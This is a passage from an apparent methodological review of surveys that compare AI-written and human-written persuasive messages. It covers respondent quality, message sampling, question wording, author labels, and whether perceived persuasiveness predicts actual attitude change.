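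Researchers can show an LLM every pair in both orders, since it won't remember the earlier comparison as a person would. They can then estimate d and g for each judge. The corrected verdicts still reflect the model's preferences, which Cai and colleagues warn can differ systematically from people's.

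## Which people, messages and writers were sampled

Balancing the order of two messages removes one bias, but the win rate still depends on who answered and what they read. Every paired survey samples respondents, messages, human writers and AI outputs. Researchers usually report the number of respondents prominently, but in most surveys so far the other three samples were much smaller.

### Respondents on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

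Several of the AI-versus-human surveys recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where answers have become hard to trust. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so their answers should be negatively correlated. On Prolific and Connect, two other recruitment platforms, most pairs were. On MTurk, more than 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, which means many workers must have given similar answers to both statements.

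Kay removed people who answered too fast, who gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or who failed at least two of four instructions such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". He also recruited a second MTurk sample limited to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Even with these common filters, the contradictory statements still correlated positively. Passing the single comprehension question in Gullison and Fu's vaccine-message survey is therefore weak evidence that someone answered carefully.

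Low pay explains at most part of why survey respondents use LLMs. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones, which is $15 an hour. They flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk, either because the respondents admitted using an LLM or because their copying and pasting suggested it. About 41% of the MTurk workers had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign that some were working together.

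Of the flagged respondents, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, against 91% of the others, even though every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that these respondents had a chatbot write their longer answers and clicked through the rest without paying attention. Respondents in a paired survey mostly click, so careless clicking is probably a bigger threat there than chatbot use.

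### Correcting for random answers

Suppose a share r of respondents choose at random, and the others choose the AI message with probability p. The random group gives the AI message half of its choices, so

observed win rate = (1 − r)p + r/2

p = (observed win rate − r/2) / (1 − r)

The complete ads in *LLM-Generated Ads* had a win rate of 59%. If 20% of the respondents had answered at random, the win rate among the rest would be (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 61%. Random answers pull a win rate toward 50%, but on average they can't create or reverse a lead.

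Kay points out that many careless respondents select the same response over and over rather than answering at random, which in a paired survey could mean always clicking the first message. The formula still works for them if the AI message comes first in half of the pairs, because they then choose it half the time.

The correction also widens the confidence interval, so a tie in a careless sample is weak evidence that attentive readers have no preference. GPT-3.5's one-line ads took 51.1% of choices on MTurk, with an interval of about 46% to 56%. If half of those workers had answered at random, the corrected win rate would be only 52%, but its interval would run from about 42% to 62%.

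Researchers can estimate r by asking the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues did this for conjoint surveys in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026). In these surveys, people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, with randomly varied features. They reran eight published studies and repeated each person's first question a few moments later with the two profiles swapped. On average, people chose the same profile only 77% of the time.

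If each answer has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Agreement of 75% implies an error rate, τ, of about 0.15. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the share of random answers, r, is twice τ, or about 0.29. Correcting for random answers raises an observed win rate of 59% to about 63%.

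This calculation assumes everyone is equally likely to make a mistake. Agreement would also be 75% if half of the respondents always answered at random and the other half never made a mistake. Then r would be 0.5 and the corrected win rate would be 68%. Repeating several pairs would help distinguish the two cases by showing whether a few people gave most of the inconsistent answers.

Careful people can also give inconsistent answers. Clayton and colleagues had excluded respondents who failed an attention check, and they found little evidence that inattention explained the remaining error. Choosing between a message and a light revision of it may be as hard as the choices in their study, and some readers will have no settled preference. The corrected win rate leaves those readers out, so researchers should report the uncorrected rate too.

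Repeating a question may also work less well with messages than with profiles. None of the 9,472 respondents in the conjoint surveys reported noticing the repetition, but a striking vaccine slogan is easier to remember than a table of a candidate's attributes. People who remember their first answer may give it again, which would make them look more reliable than they are.

### Respondents who use AI, or are AI

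The formula doesn't correct for chatbot answers, because they aren't random. Suppose people have no preference between two messages but chatbots choose the AI-written one 80% of the time. The AI message's win rate then rises from 50% to 53% if 10% of respondents pass the question to a chatbot, and to 50.3% if 1% do.

Researchers disagree about how often AI answers online surveys in place of people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that completed surveys without human help and evaded the usual quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey undetected is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks its members' identity and behavior over time.

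Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI vary widely. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer elsewhere, and most of the automated respondents looked more like scripted bots than LLMs. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% to 41% of respondents failed AI-detection tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may still be human, since people probably pay less attention at home than in a room with a researcher.

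Both sides of the dispute have kept some of their methods private. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study of ten platforms, built the detection tool it used and employs two of its authors. Westwood told the site that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool. Rothschild and colleagues, who include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, complain that Westwood withheld his code.

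The best evidence on chatbot-assisted answers comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed, so it did not rely on detection tools of this kind. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share could be higher because most of these workers also used other chatbots, but the share across Prolific could be lower because the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

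Participants can also use AI in surveys that ask only for clicks. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional AI detector doesn't check. AI use at a rate near 1% could barely change a win rate, but on MTurk both AI use and carelessness look common enough to matter.

Even attentive respondents may be unusual readers. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each. In a separate Prolific survey of 2,500 people by Sehgal and colleagues, about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. People who see this much AI text may recognize its style sooner than a parent reading a clinic's leaflet, which may make them like it more or less.

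Most of the surveys also tested English messages, and when the researchers report a country, it is usually the US or the UK. LLMs are trained on far less text in Hausa or Khmer than in English, so their advantage over a native-speaking health worker could easily be smaller in those languages.

### Why more respondents can't replace more messages

A survey of six message pairs can measure very precisely how people choose within those pairs, but a conclusion about vaccine messages in general is less certain because other pairs might have given different results. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point about language experiments in 1973, when researchers routinely tested a few words and drew conclusions about all words. Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs applied it to research on messages in 1983.

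Suppose that the AI's average lead differs from pair to pair with a standard deviation of σ(pair), and that individual answers to the same pair vary with a standard deviation of σ(answer). With k pairs and N answers spread evenly over them, the variance of the overall mean is approximately

σ(pair)² / k + σ(answer)² / N

Adding respondents shrinks only the second term. With six pairs and a σ(pair) of 1 point, the first term is 1/6, so the standard error can't fall below √(1/6), or about 0.41 points, even with a million respondents.

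The table uses the same σ(pair) and a σ(answer) of 4 points, about what you get with scores between −5 and 5 when most people give strong answers. Each respondent judges six pairs.

| Pairs in the survey | Respondents | Answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 138 | 828 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1,380 | 8,280 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 138 | 828 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 138 | 828 | 0.19 |

Recruiting ten times as many respondents hardly improves the estimate, but using 30 message pairs instead of six nearly halves the error. This requires no additional respondents, because each person judges a different set of six pairs.

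A σ(pair) of 1 point is realistic. Gullison and Fu's two group means imply that their six pairs differed by about that much, although message order may account for some of this variation. With only six pairs, a 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors on each side of the mean. The interval around their mean of 0.11 is therefore at least −0.9 to 1.2 for vaccine messages in general, more than three times as wide as for their own six pairs. Zhou and colleagues had fewer respondents (99) but used 167 pairs of fact-checks, so there is much better reason to expect their result to hold for other articles of the same kind.

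A mixed-effects model builds this uncertainty into the analysis. For a score from respondent i on pair j, it takes the form

score(i, j) = m + person(i) + pair(j) + error(i, j)

Here m is the AI's average lead, and the model treats both the respondents and the pairs as random draws from larger groups. It estimates how much the AI's lead varies between pairs and widens the interval for m to reflect that variation. It also moves extreme results for single pairs toward the average, because a pair that did exceptionally well in one survey was probably helped by luck. In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny recommended such models for psychology experiments that use a sample of stimuli.

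The statistical model can't make up for having few messages. If six pairs show a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 points. The model also assumes that the pairs resemble a random sample, but researchers usually pick messages by hand. Results from six striking tweets are weak evidence about routine clinic letters, however they are analyzed.

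### Who wrote the human messages

Whether an AI message is more persuasive than a human one can depend on who wrote the human one. In a hypothetical example, people choose the AI message over a crowd worker's 65% of the time, over a health agency's 55% of the time and over a paid consultant's 45% of the time. A researcher would find AI more persuasive than humans if they tested it only against the crowd worker, but less persuasive if they tested it only against the consultant.

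| Human writer | What an AI win would suggest | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | AI writes better than an untrained person who is paid a small fee | The worker may have made little effort or used AI |
| Health agency | AI could improve on what the public reads now | The agency also had to be accurate and avoid offense |
| Random Reddit user | AI argues better than a typical volunteer | Replies vary from careful essays to one-line jokes |
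| Paid consultant | AI could do some skilled campaign work | The result depends on the consultant's brief and time |

Studies with stronger human writers have more often ended close to a tie. Noels and colleagues report that GPT-4 roughly matched professional political consultants. But they also describe an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which AI persuaders outperformed people who earned a bonus for persuading others. Lack of effort is therefore not the only reason amateurs lose to AI.

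For a health agency deciding whether to use AI, the natural baseline is the material it already uses. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) describes a trial in which chatbots made vaccine-hesitant parents more willing to immunize their children against HPV, but no more so than standard written materials did. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, said that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". If the trial had left out the written materials, the chatbots would have looked like an improvement on current practice.

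A newer problem is that some "human" messages from crowd workers may come from a chatbot. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported LLM use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one lab repeatedly saw evidence of LLM use, in up to 45% of submissions. One telltale answer was "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

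If a chatbot wrote some of the supposedly human messages, and these are about as persuasive as the survey's AI messages, people will choose each about half the time, which pulls the overall win rate toward 50%. If AI wrote a third of the human messages, a true win rate of 59% would appear as about 56%. Researchers can avoid this by watching people write or by using messages from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, though older messages may be out of date.

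The number of writers matters as well as their skill. If two consultants write forty messages, the sample still includes only two consultants, and an unusually good or bad one would affect half of the comparisons. Adding messages from the same two people wouldn't fix this, just as adding respondents doesn't make up for having few messages.

### Which AI texts the survey used

"AI" can refer to very different systems, and even a brand name such as ChatGPT covers many models, so studies should report the exact model version and the date. Noels and colleagues cite evidence that persuasiveness rises roughly with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling in size adds about the same small amount. They also cite a case where special training made a small open model at least as persuasive as a much larger one.

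Whether AI-written messages persuade as well as human-written ones can depend on the prompt. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 24.4% of people who read nothing agreed with the claims of some propaganda articles. Agreement was 47.4% among people who read the human-written originals and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's versions. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a clearer thesis and tidier example articles, agreement rose to 46.4%, which closed about three quarters of the gap.

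According to Noels and colleagues, a short, general prompt produced messages about quitting smoking that were closer to experts' own than those produced by longer, more detailed prompts. Trying many prompts and keeping the most successful one is therefore a form of selection, like choosing among drafts.

Comparing the best of several AI drafts with unselected human texts biases the test in the AI's favor. Suppose AI and human messages are equally persuasive on average, and the strengths of both vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model. A single AI draft would win 50% of choices on average. The best of ten drafts would typically be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.62 in log-odds, and would win about 64%.

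That figure assumes that whoever picks the draft knows exactly what readers will like. If the picker's judgment correlates only 0.5 with readers' preferences, the win rate would be about 57%, still close to the 59% in *LLM-Generated Ads*, where one of the researchers chose among the AI ads. Selection could therefore explain a lead of that size, but the paper doesn't give enough information to calculate how much of the lead came from selection.

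A realistic test can include selection, because AI drafts cost almost nothing and a health officer may well ask for ten and send the best. The survey then compares an AI and an editor with a human writer, and researchers should describe it that way. Human texts can also be selected before researchers find them. Noels and colleagues mention a survey that compared AI messages about folic acid with human tweets that many people had shared. Those tweets were probably better than typical ones, which makes the AI's better result more impressive.

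Selection can also weaken the human-written messages in a comparison. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which LLMs rewrote political arguments that counted as "ineffective", and evaluators preferred the rewrites. Weak arguments leave more room for improvement, so the result shows that an LLM can improve a poor argument but not whether it would improve a good one.

Revising may also give the AI an unfair advantage, because it starts with everything the human writer produced. A human editor with the same draft might improve it just as much. Researchers could test this by having both a human editor and an LLM revise each original and comparing the two revisions. Having the AI write from scratch avoids this problem, but it also tests how well the AI chooses an argument.

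### A sample that would support a general claim

To support the claim that AI writes more persuasive vaccine messages than health agencies do, researchers could list every vaccine message that many agencies published over a year and draw 50 at random. Several current models would each write a message from the brief behind each original, using a prompt fixed in advance, and the researchers would keep the first draft. If they wanted to choose from ten AI drafts instead, they would also commission several human drafts and have the same editor choose from each set.

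The readers would be members of the public that the agencies serve, and they would read the messages in the languages they use. Repeating a few pairs would show how consistently they answer. If 600 people judged four pairs each, and the true win rate varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error on the overall win rate would be about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish 55% from an even split. If the same 600 people judged only six different pairs in total, the margin would be nearly 11 points.

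## How the question and the author label shape the answer

Even with the same readers and messages, win rates can change depending on which question researchers ask and whether they tell readers who wrote each message. Some side-by-side tests asked which message was more convincing, and others asked which one people preferred. OpenAI's test asked people to pick the more persuasive message as if they were reading it on social media. Someone may prefer one message for its style but find the other more convincing.

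### What each wording asks for

Health researchers often test campaign ads by asking people how effective the ads seem. They distinguish questions about the message itself, such as whether it is convincing (message perceptions), from questions about its effect on the person answering, such as whether it makes them less keen to vape (effects perceptions).

Rohde, Noar and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Message and Effects Perceptions*, asked both kinds of question. They randomly assigned 557 young adults to see either the US Food and Drug Administration's ads against e-cigarettes or plainer, information-only ads from the Mayo Clinic. The government ads scored higher on both measures, by 0.53 points on message perceptions (3.82 vs. 3.29) and by 0.31 on effects perceptions (4.13 vs. 3.82). Yet the two groups' intentions to vape were almost identical, at 1.59 and 1.58. Intentions were already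 so low that even a very good ad had little room to reduce them.

When Rohde and colleagues put both ratings into one statistical model, only effects perceptions predicted people's intentions and how risky they thought vaping was. They recommend the effects wording for testing messages before a campaign. People's intentions could also partly shape their ratings, since someone who never meant to vape can easily agree that an ad puts them off. Still, "which message makes you more likely to get vaccinated?" seems a better question for a health department than "which message is more convincing?"

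Respondents asked which message would persuade other people must also guess how those people would react. *The first-person effect* describes a well-known tendency to overestimate how much mass communication influences others. When respondents compare two messages, this bias cancels out if they overestimate the influence of both equally. It wouldn't cancel out if they believed that others are swayed by exclamation points and urgent phrases, which ChatGPT added to many of the vaccine messages.

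People rating a message may think of others even when the question doesn't mention them. In *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), a study of 155 students and 100 other adults, most people had more than one person or group in mind when they judged a message. The audience they imagined varied from message to message, and the more audiences they thought of, the higher they rated the message. A text with broad appeal could therefore get a higher rating than one that works better on the intended readers.

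Some scales combine these judgments. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance* adds up the answers to three questions about material promoting exercise: whether it was convincing, whether inactive people of the respondent's age would become more active after reading it, and whether it would help convince friends and family. Two messages can therefore get the same total from different combinations of answers.

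The question's wording could matter particularly when an AI wrote one of the messages. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* reports that readers who didn't know the source credited AI-written appeals with logic and clear facts, and human-written ones with stories and personal experience. Asking which message is better argued might therefore favor the AI, while asking which is more moving might favor the person. The fact-checking survey by Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between such questions, but its readers answered every question about each pair. Researchers could test the effect of wording properly by giving each reader only one of the questions, chosen at random.

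### Choosing between two weak messages

A person can choose between two messages even if neither is likely to persuade them. Someone who already supports vaccination has little room to become more supportive, and someone who firmly rejects it may not change their mind at all, but both can see that one text is clearer.

*Smokers' and Nonsmokers' Receptivity to Smoke-Free Policies and Pro- and Anti-Policy Messaging*, a study in Armenia and Georgia, found a similar pattern. Smokers rated every message in favor of smoke-free policies as less persuasive than nonsmokers did, but both groups gave their highest average rating to the message about the right to breathe clean air (3.37 among smokers, 3.67 among nonsmokers) and their lowest to the claim that the policies barely affect businesses (2.47 and 2.85). This is only indirect evidence about opponents, because not every smoker opposes these policies.

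A win rate can't measure how much either message persuades, because a forced choice produces a winner even when both messages are useless. In the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate depends only on the difference between the two messages' strengths. If the AI message has a strength of 2.4 and the human message 2.0, the AI message wins about 60% of choices, and it also wins about 60% if the strengths are −2.6 and −3.0.

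Ranking a longer list has the same limitation. In *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, 147 participants picked the most and the least effective of a set of messages. Each message's score was the share of participants who picked it as most effective minus the share who picked it as least effective. A warning about several cancers scored highest, at 29.9% − 1.4% = 28.5%. Because everyone makes one pick of each kind, the scores for the whole set add up to zero. They would not change if every message became twice as effective, as long as people made the same picks.

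An "about the same" option doesn't show whether either message is convincing, because people can choose it for two excellent messages or two poor ones. Researchers can offer "neither is convincing" as a separate answer, or also pair each message with a dull factual notice. If people barely prefer the AI message to the notice, their preference for it over the human message is little evidence that it is persuasive.

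### Labels that lower the ratings

Researchers isolate the effect of the stated author by keeping the text fixed and changing only the label. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) did this at the London School of Economics in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, using arguments of about 100 words that GPT-4 had written on invented subjects, such as a stomach drug called Celunova. The 199 British respondents read dialogues in which one character showed another an argument and said where it came from. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the second character was to act on it.

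| Stated author | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Doctor or analyst | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Arguments scored 11 to 19 points lower when attributed to an expert AI than when attributed to a human expert. Even arguments attributed to an average citizen scored 12 to 15 points higher than those attributed simply to an AI, although the difference in politics fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Describing the AI as trained on the subject didn't significantly improve its scores.

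These respondents were predicting what a fictional person would do, so their answers partly reflect their beliefs about how other people react to AI. The invented subjects may also have given the label more influence. Readers knew nothing about Celunova, so they had little to judge by except the source and the argument.

*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) applied a similar method to workplace emails. The study recruited 308 professionals and analyzed the answers of 232. People wrote all the emails, but half of the respondents saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. Before and after reading each exchange, respondents estimated how likely one employee was to follow a colleague's advice.

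The ChatGPT label reduced the shift in these estimates toward the advice by about 7 points. A strong argument increased the shift by about 19 points compared with a weak one, and a reliable sender increased it by about 21 points compared with an unreliable one. The label's effect was about the same regardless of argument strength or sender reliability.

People who judge a text for themselves also rate it lower when they think AI wrote it. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they thought ChatGPT had written it than when they thought another online worker had. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that, in the study by Karinshak and colleagues, GPT-3's vaccine messages did better than the CDC's, but people who knew the sources preferred the CDC's. Part of that reversal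 comes from the CDC being a well-known health authority, and an unknown human author might have gained much less from being named.

### Labels that help or make no difference

In some experiments, an AI label made people more receptive. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people a message that opposed their view and varied only the stated source. On universal healthcare, they rated ChatGPT as less biased than a human expert (4.21 versus 5.06), more informative (6.35 versus 5.82) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 versus 6.54).

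People were also more receptive to an opposing message about vaccination when it came from Bard, a Google chatbot, than from a social media influencer. The same was true of a message about gun control from Google's PaLM 2 compared with one from an advocacy group. Both human sources were weak comparisons, since many people distrust influencers and advocacy groups exist to persuade. The healthcare expert was a fairer comparison, but those results cover how people perceived the source and message, not how receptive they were. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

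*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an LLM tried to change people's minds as they discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some people believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. Tomaino thinks people see little point in arguing with an AI because they regard its position as fixed. When people do argue, they come up with reasons for their own view and become harder to persuade.

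Two variations support this explanation. The AI label's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded. Tomaino reports that the advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer, as is the case with a leaflet.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for written messages. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message arguing for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and reported their own opinions before and after reading. GPT-4o wrote all four messages. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest.

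On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from a 2.89-point reduction to a 0.80-point increase). Compared with no label, the AI label changed the shift by 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

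The title is a little stronger than these figures justify. A penalty of nearly 3 points compared with the human label, about 30% of the messages' average effect, would fit the data. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe the label, the estimated penalty rose to 1.82 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063). Older people did respond significantly less well to the AI label than to the human one.

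### Why the label findings differ

Teigen and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues both compared expert AI and human expert labels on political messages, but the AI label lowered scores by 11 points in the first study and 1 point in the second. The question may explain the gap, since the first study asked for predictions about a fictional character and the second asked for readers' own opinions. People may expect others to dismiss AI text more than they do themselves. The difference between rating a message and changing an opinion can't fully explain the gap, because Gallegos and colleagues' readers also rated accuracy about the same under every label.

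Their messages were also full of evidence about real policies, so readers had more to judge them by than the author's name. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which strong arguments partly offset the harm from an "AI-written" label. However, strong arguments did not reduce that harm in the email experiment.

The label's effect probably also depends on whether the reader already disagrees with the message. People who expect an opponent to be biased may be less defensive when the same argument comes from an AI. Readers who agree or have no firm view are less defensive to begin with, so the label helps less, and any distrust of AI can make the text less persuasive. This explanation assumes that people see the AI as neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144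 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive after people read a warning that it favored the other party.

Experiments with conversations have also had mixed results. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarizes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs whether people thought it was an AI or a human. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated COVID-19 conspiracies with a chatbot, and their confidence in the conspiracy fell by 7 points when the chatbot was labeled an AI and by about 13 when it was labeled a human. Participants saw the chatbot as less neutral when it was labeled an AI, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found, and there was no clear evidence that they argued with it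 less.

The size of that gap is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group, judging by the reported sample sizes. The excluded people were similar in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been less trusting. Including them would shrink the human label's lead from about 6 points to 4 if their confidence had fallen by only 7 points, and to less than 2 if it hadn't changed.

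Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, where more is at stake for them, and that attitudes toward chatbots have become more negative since the earlier experiment. If they are right about health, an AI label might weaken a vaccine message more than one about college athletes.

### What a blind test leaves open

A blind test compares the texts, so it is a good guide when readers never learn or wonder who wrote them. If a health department discloses its use of AI, the result depends on both the text and the label. Gallegos and colleagues point out that most proposed disclosure rules would leave human messages unlabeled, so the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label. Their interval includes a label penalty of up to 1.73 points, so if an AI message moves opinion 1 point further than a human one in a blind test, the labeled version could fall behind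 by about 0.7 points or keep its whole lead.

A label may affect some texts more than others, so adding a label effect from one study to a blind result from another may give the wrong answer. In Teigen and colleagues' study, political arguments with the expert AI label scored 74.3 when they used statistics but only 46.9 when they told a story, perhaps because a personal story from an AI seems invented. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly varying both the text and the label, so that some people read each text under each label.

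Showing each person only one message also helps. Someone reading a leaflet sees one label or none, whereas two labels side by side draw attention to the contrast between AI and human, as they may have done for Palmer and Spirling's informed judges. Asking people how a label would affect them, as Gullison and Fu did, measures only the effect they expect.

People still guess who wrote a message when it has no label. Among Gallegos and colleagues' unlabeled readers, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Nearly a third of these readers therefore already believed what an AI label would have told them, which may be one reason the label made so little difference.

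People can also suspect AI where there is none. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants correctly identified AI opponents about three times in four but human opponents only 52% of the time, mistaking almost half of them for AI. Participants who thought they had faced an AI moved further toward their opponent's view, but being persuaded may have influenced their guess. The guesses in Meguellati and colleagues' ad study have the same problem. If readers penalize text they suspect is AI-written, they will also penalize some human-written text.

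## Does the message people choose also change minds?

A health department that uses a paired survey to choose a message assumes that the message people judge more persuasive will also change more minds. Health communication researchers have argued about this assumption for years, because agencies often use such judgments to screen messages before a campaign. The evidence suggests that people pick the more effective of two messages somewhat more often than chance, but probably not much more.

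### How often judgments pick the more effective message

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed studies that had measured both how persuasive people judged messages to be and the messages' actual effects on outcomes such as attitudes or intentions. In 58% of 151 message-pair comparisons, the message that people judged more persuasive was also the more effective one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

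O'Keefe reports that 58% is not significantly different from chance, though it is close. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 66%, and a simple test gives a p-value just above 0.05. O'Keefe also ranked the messages within each study on both measures. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, essentially zero. This suggests less agreement than the 58% does, perhaps because a study with ten messages contributes 45 pairs to the 58% but only one correlation to the average.

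The 58% figure may understate how good the judgments were, because experiments also misidentify the better message. Suppose judgments pick the truly better message with probability q, and the experiment does so with probability e. If their errors are unrelated, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)

In an experiment with 200 people per message, where opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, a message that is truly 3 points better will score higher about 84% of the time. Agreement of 58% then implies that q is about 62%. If the true difference is only 1 point, the better message will score higher just 63% of the time, and the same agreement implies that q is about 81%. But if the true agreement is 50%, the bottom of the interval, the judgments are no better than guessing, however noisy the experiments were.

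*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested short messages early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In two pretests, people rated several of them as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. All four increased people's intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies, none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One that appealed to reciprocity seemed to work in one study but not in a nearly identical one about two weeks later.

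### Why a correlation across people doesn't rank messages

Researchers who defend these ratings point to a different statistic, the correlation between ratings and outcomes. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. Seth Noar and colleagues later combined six anti-smoking campaign studies that followed people over time. Smokers who rated the ads higher were more likely to intend to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and to report quitting behavior (0.20).

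O'Keefe responds that these correlations compare people, while a health department needs to compare messages. The two comparisons can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Four people read an AI-written message about vaccination, and four similar people read a human-written one. Each person rates the message and then reports their support for vaccination. The table lists the readers in the same order in both columns.

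| Message | Ratings (1–7) | Mean rating | Support after reading (0–100) | Mean support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 30, 40, 60, 70 | 50 |
| Human | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 36, 46, 66, 76 | 56 |

Across all eight readers, the correlation between rating and support is 0.88, far higher than in the real studies. Yet the AI message produces less support than the human message despite having a higher average rating, so anyone who chose by rating would pick the less persuasive one.

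People's ratings of a message can correlate with their later behavior even if the message does nothing. In O'Keefe's example, a smoker who has already set a date to quit finds an anti-smoking ad convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. Six months later, the first smoker is more likely to have quit, whether or not the ad had any effect. Many studies fit this account. For instance, smokers who have tried to quit before tend to rate anti-smoking ads higher, and people who have had the HPV vaccine rate messages about it higher.

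In five studies with 119 to 237 people each, Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa*, found that the data fitted the idea that perceived effectiveness leads to persuasion better than they fitted the reverse. Even if so, a message can also work in ways that readers don't count as persuasive, such as reminding them that a clinic is open on Saturday, so two messages can rank differently on perceived and actual effectiveness.

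Other defenders note that agencies have used ratings to plan campaigns that succeeded, but those successes don't show that the rejected messages would have done worse.

Measuring people's own attitudes seems to be a better way to screen messages than asking people to judge them. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, compared 22 ways of varying a message and found that their relative effects were very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. That supports using attitude change to predict which kind of message will change behavior, although averages over many studies may not hold for a particular pair of messages.

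### Can professionals predict what works?

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether campaign professionals are better than ordinary readers at judging which messages persuade. It used 172 messages on 21 issues, including marijuana legalization, student debt and border security. The messages came from real sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

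To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, and then asked everyone for their opinions. Next, they asked 1,524 practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 members of the public, to predict each message's effect. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.

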